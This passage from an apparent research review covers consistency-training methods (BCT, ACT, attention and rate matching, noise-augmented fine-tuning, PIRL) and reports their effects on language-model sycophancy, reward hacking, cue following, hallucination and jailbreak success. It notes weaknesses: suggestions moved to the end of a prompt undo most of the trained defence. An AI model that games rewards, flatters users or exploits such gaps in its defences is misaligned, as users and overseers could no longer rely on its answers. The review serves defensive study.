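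They suspect that reward hacking fell because it is brittle and varies from one prompt to the next, whereas agreeing with the user works on almost any prompt. Part of the drop may be unrelated to the consistency step, since training on the model's own answers without that step also reduced reward hacking by 7 points on average.

The faults in this experiment were artificial, and ordinary safety training seems to offer some protection. Across the consistency methods, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in a base model but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions.

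### When the added text is right

A user's suggestion can also be correct, and a good model should then take it seriously. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four consistency methods and tested them with both right and wrong suggestions. The methods were BCT, ACT, matching attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point), and rate matching, which comes from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). Rate matching rewards the model for choosing the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it.

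All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but also less likely to follow right ones, by about the same amount. On questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, it followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time before training. After training, it followed both far less often, and the drops in the two rates differed by at most 0.07.

This follows from the objective, because ignoring the suggestion minimises each of these losses. The original papers tested only wrong suggestions, so they could not show how the models treated correct ones. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right. This mostly weakened the whole effect, so the models followed more wrong suggestions too.

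The position of the suggestion also mattered. Training had always placed it before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the wrong answers the suggestion caused, and BCT made one of the two models slightly worse than before training. BCT trained with suggestions in four positions also worked when the suggestion came at the end, but on the larger model it was only half as effective against suggestions at the front.

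Many of these results come from exploratory analyses of models that had to answer with a single letter. They still suggest that the models learned to give less weight to a familiar kind of text in a familiar place, rather than to judge whether the text was right.

### Other internal targets

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduced attention matching and a method that matches the activations inside the model's feed-forward layers in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. Their program trains a small set of added weights and switches them off for the plain prompt, so one network runs both passes, but the plain pass always uses the original weights.

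Both new methods clearly beat BCT on sycophancy across five models, but BCT did better on several other problems. It eliminated the effect of attacks that tamper with the start of the model's reply, for which the internal losses gave almost no training signal.

The methods differed most on a fault in which Gemma's replies start to sound distressed after a user repeatedly rejects them. BCT reduced this almost to zero, while all three internal methods made it worse, so reducing disagreement inside the network evidently does not always improve behaviour.

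### Random noise inside the model

Noise-augmented fine-tuning is closer in form to the Siamese methods for images. Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, aim to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They add Gaussian noise to the activations of selected layers, run the model twice with independent noise, and penalise

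0.1 · KL(p₁, p₂)

averaged over the answer's tokens. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two noisy predictions. Two further terms train the clean pass on the correct answer and pull a noisy pass towards the clean prediction.

The results are mixed. Of the 20 noise settings tried on Mistral 7B, 16 beat training without noise on a set of reasoning tasks, but only three did on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the study's own 208 test prompts, accuracy on questions about causes of disease rose from 93.3% to 100%, but results on questions about animals and paintings were worse than the original model's.

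The experiments kept the weight on the KL term at 0.1, so they do not show how agreement between the two noisy passes affected the results. Grok 3 both wrote the training data and judged the answers, which may favour models that imitate its style. None of the tests involved an attacker.

### A chosen perturbation of the instructions

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, use an optimiser instead of random noise. Through reinforcement learning, they train models that answer questions about images, with a program that checks each answer and gives a reward. Such models can lose accuracy when only the wording of the instructions changes.

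A search of several gradient steps changes the embeddings of the instruction tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) to lower the expected reward, within a fixed Euclidean length. Training then adds the penalty

λ · KL(p_perturbed, p_clean)

with a stop-gradient on the clean prediction. This is close to adversarial logit pairing, because the search attacks correctness and the penalty compares outputs. The target comes from the current weights, unlike in BCT, and the reward keeps it tied to the right answer.

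The table shows the average change in accuracy over seven benchmarks when the instructions used unfamiliar templates. PIRL is the full method, which also uses five templates and a more detailed reward. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | −2.9 | −1.3 |
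| The same, with five templates | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| PIRL | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The original models were already steady, so PIRL mainly prevents a weakness that standard reinforcement learning introduces, while keeping most of the accuracy that such training gains. The optimiser may not be responsible for this benefit. On the exam questions, the average change was 0.0 without the adversarial search and +0.6 with it, a difference within the 1.5 points that Tang and colleagues treat as inconclusive. They also point out that a perturbed embedding may not correspond to any real sentence.

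### Attacks designed against the trained model

Irpan and colleagues tested the models on kinds of jailbreaks that were included in training and kinds that were not, but they report no attack designed specifically against the trained models. A more thorough search might find more failures, as it did for logit pairing in 2018, so the 2.9% attack success rate against Gemini trained with BCT is a minimum.

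Moving the suggestions to a different position, without any adversarial search, undid most of ACT's benefit, which gives some reason for concern. Irpan and colleagues expected a similar weakness against jailbreaks that put their text last, because ACT's loss covers only what follows the added text. In their tests, however, ACT still reduced the success of such attacks.

Gupta and colleagues cite work by Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) that uses ACT against adaptive attacks on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Irpan and colleagues had turned off this reasoning in all their Gemini experiments.
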